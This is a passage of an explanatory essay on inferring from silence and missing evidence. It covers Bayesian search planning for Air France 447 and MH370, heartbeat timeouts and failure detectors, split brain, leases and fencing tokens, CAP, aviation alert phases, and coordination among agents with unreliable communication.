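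Sosinski found a broken ice chest handle on the boat and realised how Aldridge had fallen. He and a Coast Guard controller used this better information to work out that the accident must have happened between about 25 and 40 miles offshore. At 8:30 a.m. the team entered this range into SAROPS, and most of the particles moved south.

The new map was still based on the assumption that Aldridge was drifting, but he had swum to a lobster buoy anchored to the seabed and was holding on to it. He could see aircraft searching at least a mile to the east and guessed why. He cut the buoy loose and swam east with it until he reached another one.

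Early that afternoon SAROPS crashed under the load of the long search. An officer on duty looked at its latest map and pointed out a simple line for the helicopter to fly. The crew set off along it at 2:46 p.m. and saw Aldridge twelve minutes later, about eleven and a half hours after he fell in.

Gurley and Stone (2016) credit SAROPS with helping to save him. Stone helped design the program, but the claim is reasonable, since the officer chose the line from a SAROPS map. However, the decisive correction came from the broken handle, which the program could use only after two people had worked out what it meant.

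A single rescue can't show how much computer planning improves searches in general. In INFORMS's *Search Theory Search research*, Stone recalls a comparison from submarine hunting, from a time when an early computer planner and the old manual method were both in use. Searches planned with the computer had about twice the probability of detection. However, this figure comes from the system's own developers, who had finished the work by about 1981, and it concerns submarines rather than people in the water.

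### Searches on land

A person lost on land doesn't drift, so planners use statistics on lost-person behaviour, which record where searchers found people in earlier cases, to estimate how far the person has gone. Koester and Greatbatch (2016), in *Missing Aircraft Crash Sites and Spatial Relationships to the Last Radar Fix*, name Syrotuck as the first to describe the straight-line distances from last known position to the place of discovery. Planners can draw these distances as rings on a map and give each ring a probability. They often treat the ring meant to contain 95 per cent of cases as the practical limit of the search. They update the probabilities by the same rule as at sea.

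Koester and Greatbatch applied the same approach to aircraft that went missing in the continental United States between 2002 and 2008, nearly all of them over land. In the 216 cases with radar data, half the wrecks lay within 0.8 nautical miles of the last radar position and three quarters within 5.5. Because the inner circle is so small, a square mile inside it is about ninety times as likely to contain the wreck as one in the ring between those two distances. Searchers therefore have a strong reason to search the centre thoroughly before spreading out, on foot if the terrain hides wreckage from the air.

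The outer limit, reported as 45.4 nautical miles with 5 per cent of aircraft beyond it, is less certain. It is the average distance plus two standard deviations, which need not mark off exactly 5 per cent when a few distances are very long. The data also include only aircraft whose crash sites were known, so the statistics may understate the distances for the aircraft that are hardest to find.

For helicopters, the median distance was 3.2 nautical miles, though there were only 11 cases. One proposed explanation for this distance is that helicopters often fly low enough to leave radar coverage long before anything goes wrong. The last contact is then the point where the helicopter left coverage, which may be far from the accident.

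### Air France 447

The search for Air France flight 447 took almost two years, largely because the aircraft's beacons were silent. The airliner disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It had been sending its position by satellite every ten minutes, and according to Stone and colleagues, it sent the last report at 02:10:34 UTC. No message of any kind arrived after 02:14:26. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, concluded from this that the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles of its last known position.

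The last known position was accurate to about 10 metres, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the last few minutes of flight. The circle still covered about 17,000 square kilometres of ocean, and the seabed was about 14,000 feet down.

Searchers found the first debris and bodies on the sixth day. Two ships then listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days, until the batteries were probably flat, and heard nothing. In August 2009 a ship towed sonar over an area to the south that the listening ships hadn't covered. For the 2010 search, a group of oceanographers simulated the drift of bodies and debris backwards in time and left out the results they considered outliers. They then drew a rectangle north and west of the last known position. They were 95 per cent confident that it contained the wreck. Sonar teams searched the rectangle and then beyond it, and again found nothing.

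In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues to combine all the evidence. They started from three scenarios. The first, with a weight of 0.35, made every point in the circle equally likely. The second, also weighted 0.35, concentrated the probability near the centre, because in nine earlier accidents where crews had lost control at cruising altitude, all the aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The third traced the recovered bodies back to possible crash sites. They gave it slightly less weight, 0.30, because the currents were so uncertain that the possible sites spread far beyond the circle.

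These scenarios lead to very different searches. Koester and Greatbatch report that the wreck was found 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The uniform scenario gives a probability of less than 3 per cent that the wreck lies within that distance, while the scenario based on earlier accidents gives about 28 per cent.

The team then applied the update rule once for each failed search.

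| Failed search | Dates | Factor applied to the weight of a searched location |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for debris | 1–6 June 2009 | Between 0.7 and 1 |
| Ships listening for beacons | June–July 2009 | 0.23 |
| Sonar south of the last position | August 2009 | 0.1 |
| Sonar in and around the rectangle | April–May 2010 | 0.1 |

The search for debris hardly changed the map. The team calculated that aircraft should have found something much sooner than the sixth day. Their model made this delay so unlikely that they distrusted the result and allowed a 0.7 probability that, for unknown reasons, the search had been ineffective for most of that time.

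The beacon search mattered much more. The team gave a working beacon a 0.9 chance of being detected within 1,730 metres of a ship's track, and each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons had survived or failed independently, the ships would have detected at least one with probability 0.92. But the recorders may have been so close together that one impact would destroy both beacons, which would lower the probability to 0.72. The team gave this second case three times the weight of the first, for a combined probability of 0.77. It therefore multiplied the probability of each location the ships had covered by 0.23, then renormalised. These numbers imply a 0.16 probability that both beacons were dead.

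The team had doubts about the beacons, so it drew a second map that assumed both had failed. On that assumption, hearing no signal was not evidence against any area, and the area near the last known position regained the probability it had lost. The BEA planned its 2011 search from the map that included the 0.77 figure. The search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck after a week, on 3 April.

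The wreck lay in water that the listening ships had covered thoroughly, in a high-probability part of the dead-beacon map. The BEA recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it made no sound. Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed and that this was why the search had been so long and difficult.

Looking back, they would have changed two things. The drift of the bodies is evidence about the crash site however the accident happened, but they had treated it as a separate scenario, as if it were an alternative to a loss of control. They wrote that it would have been better to give the other two scenarios equal weight and multiply the resulting probability at each location by how well that location fits the drift evidence. Suppose two areas start out equally likely, and the drift evidence fits one of them three times as well as the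 other. Multiplying gives the better-fitting area a probability of 0.75, while treating the drift as a scenario with a weight of 0.30 gives it only 0.575.

They would also have estimated the state of the beacons and the location of the wreck together, as the planners did in the two-area example above to avoid counting a dead beacon's silence twice. The BEA would then have had a single map, in which the failed search raised the probability that the beacons were dead, instead of two maps to choose between.

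The paper also claims that planning the 2010 search without a Bayesian approach, meaning one built on this kind of updating, delayed the discovery by up to a year. Here the authors are judging their own method. The planners did draw the 2010 rectangle without evidence that the authors later used, notably the nine earlier accidents. But if they had used a Bayesian analysis in early 2010, they would also have had to decide how far to trust the beacon search. If they had trusted it too much, they could still have started in the wrong place.

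### When the last contact doesn't fix a position

The Air France planners could draw a circle because the aircraft came down within minutes of its last report. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard, flew on for hours. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, stopped working about 40 minutes into the flight. According to *Ocean Infinity resumes search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370* (Heuer, 2026), military radar tracked the aircraft as it turned west across the Malay Peninsula, then lost it over the Indian Ocean. According to SlashGear's *Search For Malaysian Airlines Flight Resumes 12 Years After It Vanished*, satellite data later indicated that it had continued south for hours, perhaps until it ran out of fuel.

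Dead reckoning from the last radar position helps little after such a long flight. An airliner that flies for six hours at 450 knots can end up 2,700 nautical miles away, and a circle of that radius has more than 4,500 times the area of the one around Air France 447's last known position. The satellite data ruled out most of that area but still left a large part of the southern Indian Ocean.

Malaysia, China and Australia searched about 120,000 square kilometres for flight MH370 before giving up in January 2017. AGI's *Volo MH370, riprendono le ricerche dell'aereo scomparso nel 2014* (2026) reports that investigators have attributed three pieces of wing with certainty to the aircraft, from Réunion, Tanzania and Mauritius. The first was found more than sixteen months after the crash, and the three have not established where the aircraft came down. The Air France team had bodies that had drifted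 for only five to ten days, but tracing their drift back still gave an area larger than the circle around the aircraft's last known position.

The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched for flight MH370 without success in 2018 and began again in March 2025, at a new site of 15,000 square kilometres. By January 2026 it had surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres in 28 days of work, and Malaysia's air accident investigators announced that it had not found the wreck, as KIOS reported in *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up empty* (2026). In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract by a year so that the company could survey the rest. The company will be paid $70 million only if it finds the wreckage, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). The search was due to resume on 6 December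 2026. The Straits Times' *MH370 families hope resumed search will finally bring answers after 12 years* (2026), published the day before, reported that the Malaysian news agency Bernama was still waiting for the transport ministry to confirm the latest developments.

What searchers can infer from these failures depends on how likely the wreck was to be at the site in the first place. A University of Liverpool article, *Could statistics help in the continuing search for MH370?* (2014), called it "a fundamental question" whether the missing object is there at all. For Air France 447, the planners could set the probability that the wreck lay inside their circle at 1. Suppose, for illustration, that MH370 had a 0.5 chance of being in the new site, with every part equally likely, and that sonar has a 0.9 chance of detecting a wreck in the area it searches. After a failed search of half the site,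 the probability that the wreck lies in the other half rises from 0.25 to 0.32, so finishing the survey makes more sense than before. But the probability that it lies outside the site also rises, from 0.5 to 0.65. If searchers find nothing in the other half either, the probability that the wreck is outside the site reaches 0.91, and they will have little reason to search the same seabed again unless they come to doubt their sonar.

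## What does silence mean, and how long should one wait?

The silence from Air France 447's beacons could have meant either that the wreckage was not in the area being searched or that both beacons had failed. Most silences are ambiguous in the same way. If a scout was due to call at 14:20 and hasn't, the scout may have come to harm, the radio link may have failed, the call may be late, or the scout may have had nothing to report.

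The last explanation is the easiest to rule out. A *heartbeat* is a message sent at regular intervals, even when there is no news, to show that the sender is still working. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the scout has failed, and the radio loses 10 per cent of a working scout's messages. If the scout calls only with news, and has some in one minute out of five, three silent minutes raise the probability of failure from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If the scout calls every minute, with or without news, three silent minutes raise it to 91 per cent.

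Heartbeats also make the lack of a warning informative. While they keep arriving, the team knows that a scout watching the bridge could have reported damage and didn't.

### What missed heartbeats show

The 91 per cent comes from Bayes' rule. A failed scout is certain to be silent, and a working scout misses n heartbeats in a row with probability 0.1ⁿ, if each loss is independent of the others. The probability of failure after n misses is therefore

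0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ).

Each miss multiplies the odds of failure by ten, from 1 to 99 at the start to 1,000 to 99 after three.

Losses are often not independent, because a dead link stops every message. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the whole link is down, whatever the scout's condition. The probability that all n heartbeats from a working scout are lost is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ, which never falls below 0.05.

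| Heartbeats missed in a row | Probability of failure, independent losses only | With a 5% chance that the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 17% |
| 4 | 99% | 17% |

A team that overlooks the link will be 91 per cent sure after three misses that it has lost its scout, when the right figure is about 17 per cent. The link is the likelier culprit, with a probability of 83 per cent. Waiting for more heartbeats hardly helps, because a dead link explains ten misses as well as it explains three. (Over several hours the figure would creep up again, since the scout could fail during the silence and someone might repair the link.)

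Evidence about the link is far more useful. If another teammate's call comes through on the same link during the silence, the link is working and the probability that the scout has failed returns to 91 per cent. If that teammate also misses three heartbeats, the probability drops to about 1.2 per cent, because a dead link would explain both silences. This assumes that the two teammates fail independently, which would be a poor assumption if one avalanche could hit both.

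### Choosing a timeout

A *timeout* is the length of silence after which the receiver acts as if the sender has failed. If it is too short, the receiver raises false alarms. If it is too long, a sender who really has failed waits for help. With one heartbeat a minute and independent losses of 10 per cent, the trade-off looks like this:

| Alarm after this many misses in a row | False alarms about a working scout | Longest time to notice a real failure |
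|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 a day | 1 minute |
| 2 | 13 a day | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1.3 a day | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 1 in 8 days | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 1 in 77 days | 5 minutes |

In the table, each extra minute of waiting cuts false alarms by a factor of ten. But the table leaves out link failures, and a storm that blocks the radio for six minutes would set off an alarm at every waiting time listed.

The right timeout also depends on what the team will do when it expires. Suppose that finding a scout who has failed is worth five times the effort of sending someone to look. Sending someone is worthwhile once the probability of failure exceeds 20 per cent. If messages are lost independently, the team should send someone after two missed messages. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the link is dead, the probability of failure never exceeds 17 per cent, so the team would never send someone because of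 silence alone. It should first try something easier, such as calling on another channel.

### Why no timeout is certain

In an *asynchronous* system, messages have no maximum delay, so no timeout can be fully reliable. Suppose a receiver concludes that the sender has crashed after ten minutes of silence. The sender may have crashed at the start, or it may be working and its message will take eleven minutes. The receiver has received nothing in either case, so it must make the same decision in both, and that decision is wrong if the sender is working. A longer timeout fails in the same way when a message takes even longer, and a receiver with no timeout waits forever for a sender that crashed.

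This matters most when a group has to agree on something. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) studied processes (running programs) that must agree on a single yes or no. They proved that in an asynchronous system, where delays have no limit, any method that never gives conflicting answers might never finish, even if only one process is faulty. No method can therefore guarantee agreement in every case, but this doesn't mean that agreement usually fails. The abstract notes that solutions exist when delays have a limit.

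In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg asked how much a group must know about failures to overcome this. Their *failure detector* is a component that gives each process a list of the other processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong and can change. They describe detectors by two properties. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects processes that crash, and *accuracy* limits how often it suspects working ones.

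A group of processes can reach agreement even if its failure detectors make infinitely many mistakes. This works if a majority of the processes keep working, every crashed process is eventually suspected permanently, and, from some point on, at least one working process is not suspected by any other. Agreement does not require identifying that process or detecting when that point has arrived.

The method works because a false suspicion only causes delay. The processes take turns proposing a decision, and each proposer first asks a majority which proposal they last accepted. If the others wrongly suspect the proposer, the round fails and the next process takes its turn. Two rounds can't produce conflicting decisions, because any two majorities share at least one member, and that member tells the new proposer what it accepted. Once a process that nobody suspects gets its turn, the group can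 reach a decision.

Harvard's *Failure detectors* notes that most systems base these detectors on timing, usually with heartbeats and timeouts. A common refinement is to lengthen the timeout after each false alarm. If delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false alarms stop. Until then, a timeout is "just a guess that something is wrong" (Kleppmann, 2016, *How to do distributed locking*).

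### When both sides carry on

A wrong guess is most dangerous when the receiver responds by taking over the sender's job. Suppose a main desk directs a rescue helicopter and a standby desk takes over if the main desk fails. If the link between the desks breaks, the standby desk hears nothing and starts giving orders. But the main desk is still directing the crew, so the helicopter receives two sets of orders, a failure engineers call *split brain*.

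In October 2018, maintenance work at GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, cut the connection between its main data centre on the US East Coast and a network hub for 43 seconds (*October 21 post-incident analysis*, 2018). The software that manages GitHub's databases treated this as a failure. A majority of the software's controllers could still reach one another, and they made databases on the West Coast the new primary copies, the ones that accept changes. But the East Coast databases had already accepted several seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases.

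Neither side now had a complete record. By the time engineers understood the problem, the West Coast copies had been accepting new changes for nearly 40 minutes, and the engineers couldn't switch back without losing data. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. The majority vote had worked as intended, but it couldn't recover changes that the old primary copies had accepted and not yet passed on. A one-minute timeout would have outlasted this break, but it would also have delayed the response to a real failure. GitHub instead stopped the software from moving primary copies between regions.

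### Leases and fencing tokens

A *lease* is a right to act that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. Suppose a rescue centre gives the main desk control of the helicopter until 14:30. If the desk can't reach the centre to renew, it must stop giving orders at 14:30. The centre waits until then before giving control to the standby desk. Nobody needs to know whether the main desk has failed, because its authority expires either way. But if the main desk fails early in its lease, nobody is in charge until the lease expires. A shorter lease reduces this gap but makes it more likely that a working desk will lose control because of a brief radio fault.

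A lease depends on the holder noticing in time that it has expired. If the main desk writes an order at 14:29 and a messenger delivers it at 14:40, the crew gets an order from a desk that no longer has control. Kleppmann describes the same fault in software. A program obtains a lease on a file, then freezes while the computer clears unused memory. Such pauses are usually short, but some have lasted minutes. The lease expires, a second program obtains it and changes the file, and the first program resumes and overwrites the change. Checking the clock just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write.

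The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time the lease is granted. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets token 33 and the second gets 34. Each program sends its token with every request, and the storage system refuses any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 33, the storage system refuses because it has already handled a request with token 34. The helicopter crew could do the same by refusing order 33 after receiving order 34.

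The resource itself has to check the numbers, and it can reject an old holder only after it has received a newer number. Suppose the second program reads the file without sending its token. The first program's late write still goes through, and the second program then overwrites it using the contents it read before that write. Kleppmann therefore recommends sending tokens with every access, including reads. Some resources, such as a one-lane bridge, can't check tokens, so they need a generous margin between the end of one lease and the start of the next.

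Majority voting doesn't remove the need for tokens if the votes depend on clocks. Kleppmann criticized Redlock, a method in which a program holds a lock if a majority of five servers vote to grant it. Suppose the first program gets votes from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so C's vote expires early and C votes for a second program, which also gets votes from D and E. Both programs now have three of the five votes. Redlock's designer published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann acknowledged that it made some good points but stood by his conclusions.

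How much of this protection a team needs depends on how much harm a double grant would do. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. A simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough if a double grant would only make two programs send the same email, but not if it could lead to a patient receiving the wrong dose of a drug.

### The CAP theorem

Leases and tokens stop two holders from acting at once, but they do it by making someone wait or refusing someone's request. The *CAP theorem* shows that a system which keeps shared data in several places can't always avoid this. The letters stand for three properties:

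- *Consistency*: every read returns the result of the latest completed write, as if there were only one copy of the data.
- *Availability*: every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a proper answer, not an error.
- *Partition tolerance*: the system keeps its guarantees even when the network splits into parts that can't exchange messages.

The theorem states that no system can guarantee all three. During a partition, it must either refuse some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers.

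For the proof, suppose two desks each keep a copy of the record that shows whether the helicopter is free, and the link between them fails. At 14:10 the north desk books the helicopter. At 14:15 a caller asks the south desk whether it is free. The south desk has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had booked anything, in which case the right answer would be "free". So it must either give that answer, which is now wrong, or decline to answer. Waiting for the link to return also counts as declining, because the link may stay down indefinitely.

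The theorem forces a sacrifice only during a partition. The common summary, "choose two out of three", is misleading because nobody who relies on a network can choose to have no partitions. The sacrifice can also differ from one request to the next. The south desk could answer questions about the helicopter, with a warning that the record may be old, while refusing to take bookings.

GitHub faced a similar choice after its connection came back, because the copies of its data still differed. It paused some services to protect users' data, putting integrity ahead of usability and a quick recovery. Meanwhile, it kept answering many read requests from copies that were hours out of date, so users saw inconsistent information.

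### How aviation turns silence into action

Air traffic controllers have to act before they are certain what has happened to a silent aircraft, but they can't launch a search whenever a pilot misses a call. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out three phases of escalating response. ICAO's *Annex 12* (2024) defines the phases and what rescue centres do in each. Annex 11 gives the time limits, which SKYbrary's *Alerting Service* summarises.

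| Phase | Meaning | Main triggers based on silence or lateness | What the rescue centre does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | There is doubt about the safety of the aircraft and its occupants | 30 minutes without a message after one was due, or after the first failed attempt to make contact, whichever is earlier; or 30 minutes past the latest estimated arrival time | Helps controllers evaluate incoming reports quickly |
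| Alert | There is apprehension about their safety | Further calls and inquiries bring no news; or an aircraft with clearance to land is 5 minutes late and out of contact | Alerts search and rescue units |
| Distress | It is reasonably certain that they are in grave and imminent danger | Wider inquiries also fail and point to distress; or the fuel must have run out | Sends units out, estimates the position and its uncertainty, and sets the search area |

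Other evidence, such as a report of damage, can start the later phases even without silence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Chapter 3. Emergency Services* gives the same limits.

The limits are shorter where silence is stronger evidence. An aircraft in mid-flight can miss a call for many harmless reasons, so the limit is half an hour. An aircraft about to land should be on the runway within minutes, so the limit is five minutes. The fuel limit doesn't depend on messages, because fuel runs out whether or not the radio works. Between the first phase and the last, the rules require controllers to ask other people instead of just waiting longer, which is how to get past the 17 per cent in the scout example. Annex 11 sets no time limit for moving from uncertainty to alert, or from alert to distress, after inquiries fail, so controllers have to judge when to take those steps.

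The disappearance of flight MH370 shows how the procedure can stall. The Malaysian investigators' *Safety Investigation Report MH370 (9M-MRO)* sets out the stricter national rules. Controllers had to declare the uncertainty phase within 3 minutes of a missed position report, the alert phase within another 30 minutes, and the distress phase one hour after the uncertainty phase began.

The last radio message came at 01:19 Malaysian time, as Kuala Lumpur handed the flight over to controllers in Ho Chi Minh City. Those controllers should have reported by 01:27 that they couldn't reach the aircraft. They didn't call until 01:39, possibly because they had been busy trying to contact it. The investigators calculated that Kuala Lumpur should have declared the distress phase at 02:27. The distress message went out at 06:32, about four hours late.

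A mistaken reassurance caused much of the delay. When the supervisor in Kuala Lumpur phoned Malaysia Airlines, staff told him their tracking system showed the aircraft in Cambodian airspace. He took this to mean that it was still flying and did nothing more. At 02:33 the airline also supplied coordinates, which Kuala Lumpur passed on to Ho Chi Minh City. The system had calculated these positions from the flight plan and updated them every thirty minutes. The updates looked like heartbeats, but they would have continued whatever had happened to the aircraft. According to ICAO's *Case Study* of the flight, the airline told controllers at 03:30 that the positions were projections. The supervisor did not activate the rescue centre for another two hours.

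No one can know whether an earlier alarm would have saved anyone. It might have improved the last known position, since military radar didn't lose the aircraft until 02:22. The radar operators took no action because they regarded the aircraft as friendly. National rules required controllers to inform military radar units if they thought an aircraft was lost, but the controller responsible for the flight didn't.

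## How should teammates act when they cannot tell what the others know?

The controllers and the military radar operators could have telephoned each other to combine what they knew about flight MH370. When the link is down, team members must choose without knowing what the others have learned or are about to do. A member who acts on a good estimate of the state can then still leave the team worse off.

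### Two robots and one piece of news

Suppose two robots are looking for a target that is in either the north or the south. A robot that searches the right area always finds it. The link between them fails. One robot then learns that the target is in the south with probability 0.8. Its partner doesn't have this news and can't receive it.

In the first case, the robots had agreed to split up, and the robot with the news is covering the north. It should stay there, because its partner is already covering the south and together they are certain to find the target. If it moved south, nobody would search the north, and the chance of finding the target would fall from 1 to 0.8. A robot working alone should go south, because that would raise its chance of finding the target from 0.2 to 0.8.

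In the second case, lifting the target takes two robots, and both had agreed to go north. Given the news, that plan succeeds with probability 0.2. If the informed robot goes south alone, each area has one robot and the probability of success falls to 0. If both went south, it would be 0.8. The news therefore raises the team's probability of success by 0.6 if the robots can share it, but doesn't raise it at all if they can't.

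The informed robot's estimate is correct in both cases, but the value of moving depends on where its partner is. Sometimes a robot should still depart from the plan. Suppose that in the first case a robot finds a target in its area only half the time. Splitting up then gives a 0.5 chance of a find. If both robots search the south and their misses are independent, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Switching helps whenever a robot's chance of detecting a target in its area is below 75 per cent.

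The lifting case gets harder if the partner may have heard the news too. Let p be the probability that the partner will go south. Going south then succeeds with probability 0.8p and going north with probability 0.2(1 − p), so south is better if p is above 0.2. But the partner's choice depends in the same way on what it expects the first robot to do, so even a robot that is sure its partner has heard the news may not know where its partner will go. Kaufman (2010), in *Local Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, names this infinite regress as one of the two main difficulties for agents that communicate irregularly.

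### The coordinated attack problem

The *coordinated attack problem*, which Gray introduced in 1978, shows how far the regress goes. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

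General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, and so won't attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would be in doubt, so the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

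A cleverer exchange of messages doesn't help. Suppose some procedure guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so would attack even if it were lost. Since the procedure guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must then attack without having received it. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages are left and B has to attack without having heard of any plan.

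The generals lack *common knowledge*, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) restates the result. If there is no limit on how late a message may be, it can never become common knowledge that any message has arrived. But if a procedure guarantees that the generals attack only together, their attack must be common knowledge when it happens. So under such a procedure, generals who won't attack without a message never attack.

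Announcing a fact can be useful even when everyone already knows it. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both could already see, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have known that he was muddy. Since he didn't know, she must be muddy too. Without the announcement, she would have learned nothing from Bob's "no", because he might not have known that anyone was muddy. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped either.

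A radio call creates common knowledge, as the father's announcement does, if everyone hears it and everyone knows that everyone hears it, but passing the same words from one person to the next does not. Halpern and Moses also describe common knowledge that comes from belonging to a community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means. A team that loses its link can no longer make announcements, but it still has this second kind of common knowledge, including any procedures its members agreed on in advance.

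### When high probability is enough

The proof rules out a guarantee, but most teams don't need one. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if both divisions attack together, −30 if only one attacks, and 0 if neither does. Each message has a 0.1 chance of being lost, independently of the others. In each procedure below, B attacks if it receives at least one copy of the order.

| Procedure | Both attack | One attacks alone | Expected payoff |
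|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the order once and attacks | 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| A sends the order once and attacks only if B's acknowledgement arrives | 0.81 | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| A sends the order twice and attacks | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.6 |
| A sends the order three times and attacks | 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.96 |

Waiting for an acknowledgement keeps A from attacking alone, but it lowers the payoff because B may now attack alone and a second journey can fail. Sending the same order twice also takes two journeys but works much better.

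The ranking changes if losses aren't independent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the route is closed all night and no messenger can get through. Sending three copies of the order then has an expected payoff of only about 8.0, because A attacks alone whenever the route is closed. The expected payoff is about 9.5 if A sends three copies, B sends three acknowledgements, and A attacks only if at least one acknowledgement arrives, because its arrival shows A that the route is open.

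These calculations need a loss rate, but Halpern explains that theorists usually leave such probabilities out because they are hard to estimate. For instance, messages often fail because too many people are sending at once, which is hard to predict. Halpern also notes that randomised methods can reach agreement with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even in the asynchronous setting where Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that agreement cannot be guaranteed.

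Teams can also relax the timing of their actions. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge, which correspond to teammates acting within a fixed time of each other or to all of them acting eventually, and show that real systems can often attain these. Two robots lifting a target may not need to act at the same moment, as the generals do, if the first to arrive can wait for the second.

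### Planning for a team that may lose contact

Most teams make many choices in a row, and each choice changes the situation for the others. The standard model for this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions;
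- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state;
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions.

A plan gives each agent a rule that turns its own history of observations into its next action. The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose two robots each have three actions and receive one of two observations after each step. Over four steps, each robot needs an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, rules for one robot and about 206 trillion pairs of rules. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis state in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays* that finding the best plan is provably intractable in general.

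The problem would be much easier if messages were instant, free and reliable. The agents could pool their observations before every action, and a single controller could choose what each of them does. If every message takes exactly one step, the agents share everything up to the previous step, and each also has one new private observation. The team's plan then gives each agent a short rule for responding to that observation, such as "go in if you see the door open, otherwise wait". The others know the rule but not what the agent has seen.

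Spaan and colleagues combine the two settings for links that are sometimes fast and sometimes slow. If p is the probability that messages arrive before the next action, the value of an action is approximately

R + p F₀ + (1 − p) F₁,

where R is the immediate reward, F₀ is the expected future reward if the next messages arrive in time, and F₁ is the expected future reward if they arrive one step late. The formula is exact if no message is ever more than one step late. For longer gaps, the agents fall back on what they all knew when they last exchanged information. Each works out what could have happened since then and chooses the joint action that is best on average, ignoring its own newer observations. Because all of them do the same calculation from the same information, their choices fit together.

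Under this rule, the informed robot in the two-robot example would disregard its news and stay with the plan. That is right when the robots always detect the target or when they must lift it together. When they detect it only half the time, following the rule lowers the team's result from 0.6 to 0.5.

Kaufman argues for using such private information. In simulations, and in a camera surveillance task with real data, approximate methods for acting on local information often did better than a method that guarantees coordinated choices. *Local Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* also compares these methods with fully decentralised decisions, and the best choice depended on the task. Acting only on common knowledge prevents clashes, so it is most useful where clashes would do serious harm.

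A team can partly reconcile the two positions by agreeing on rules instead of actions. *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2024) plans from the viewpoint of an imaginary coordinator who has only the information that both agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a rule for turning its current private state into an action, so each can use what it alone knows and still allow for how the other will use its own information. In this model, an agent's decision not to call is also informative, because the rules specify when it should call. However, the model assumes that each agent can tell whether the other tried to communicate, even when the message didn't get through, and a team with a dead radio can't tell this.

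Spaan and colleagues tested how much a wrong assumption about the communication link can hurt a team's performance. Two simulated robots had to meet in a corner of a maze and both declare their arrival. A correct joint declaration earned a reward of 10, while a wrong or uncoordinated one brought a penalty of 1 for each robot. A plan that assumed instant messages did far worse when messages never arrived in time. A plan that assumed messages would arrive in time half the time did well at every rate they tested. But the effect of delay depends on the task, and it was very small in two of their four test problems.

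In a smaller maze, the robots could choose between a route with a penalty of 0.1 per move and one with a penalty of 0.15. When messages always arrived in time, they took the lower-penalty route, and their average reward was 5.73. They took the same route when messages never arrived in time, but their average reward fell to 2.61. When messages failed only along that route, the robots took the other one because the benefit of staying in contact outweighed the extra penalty, and their average reward was 5.22.

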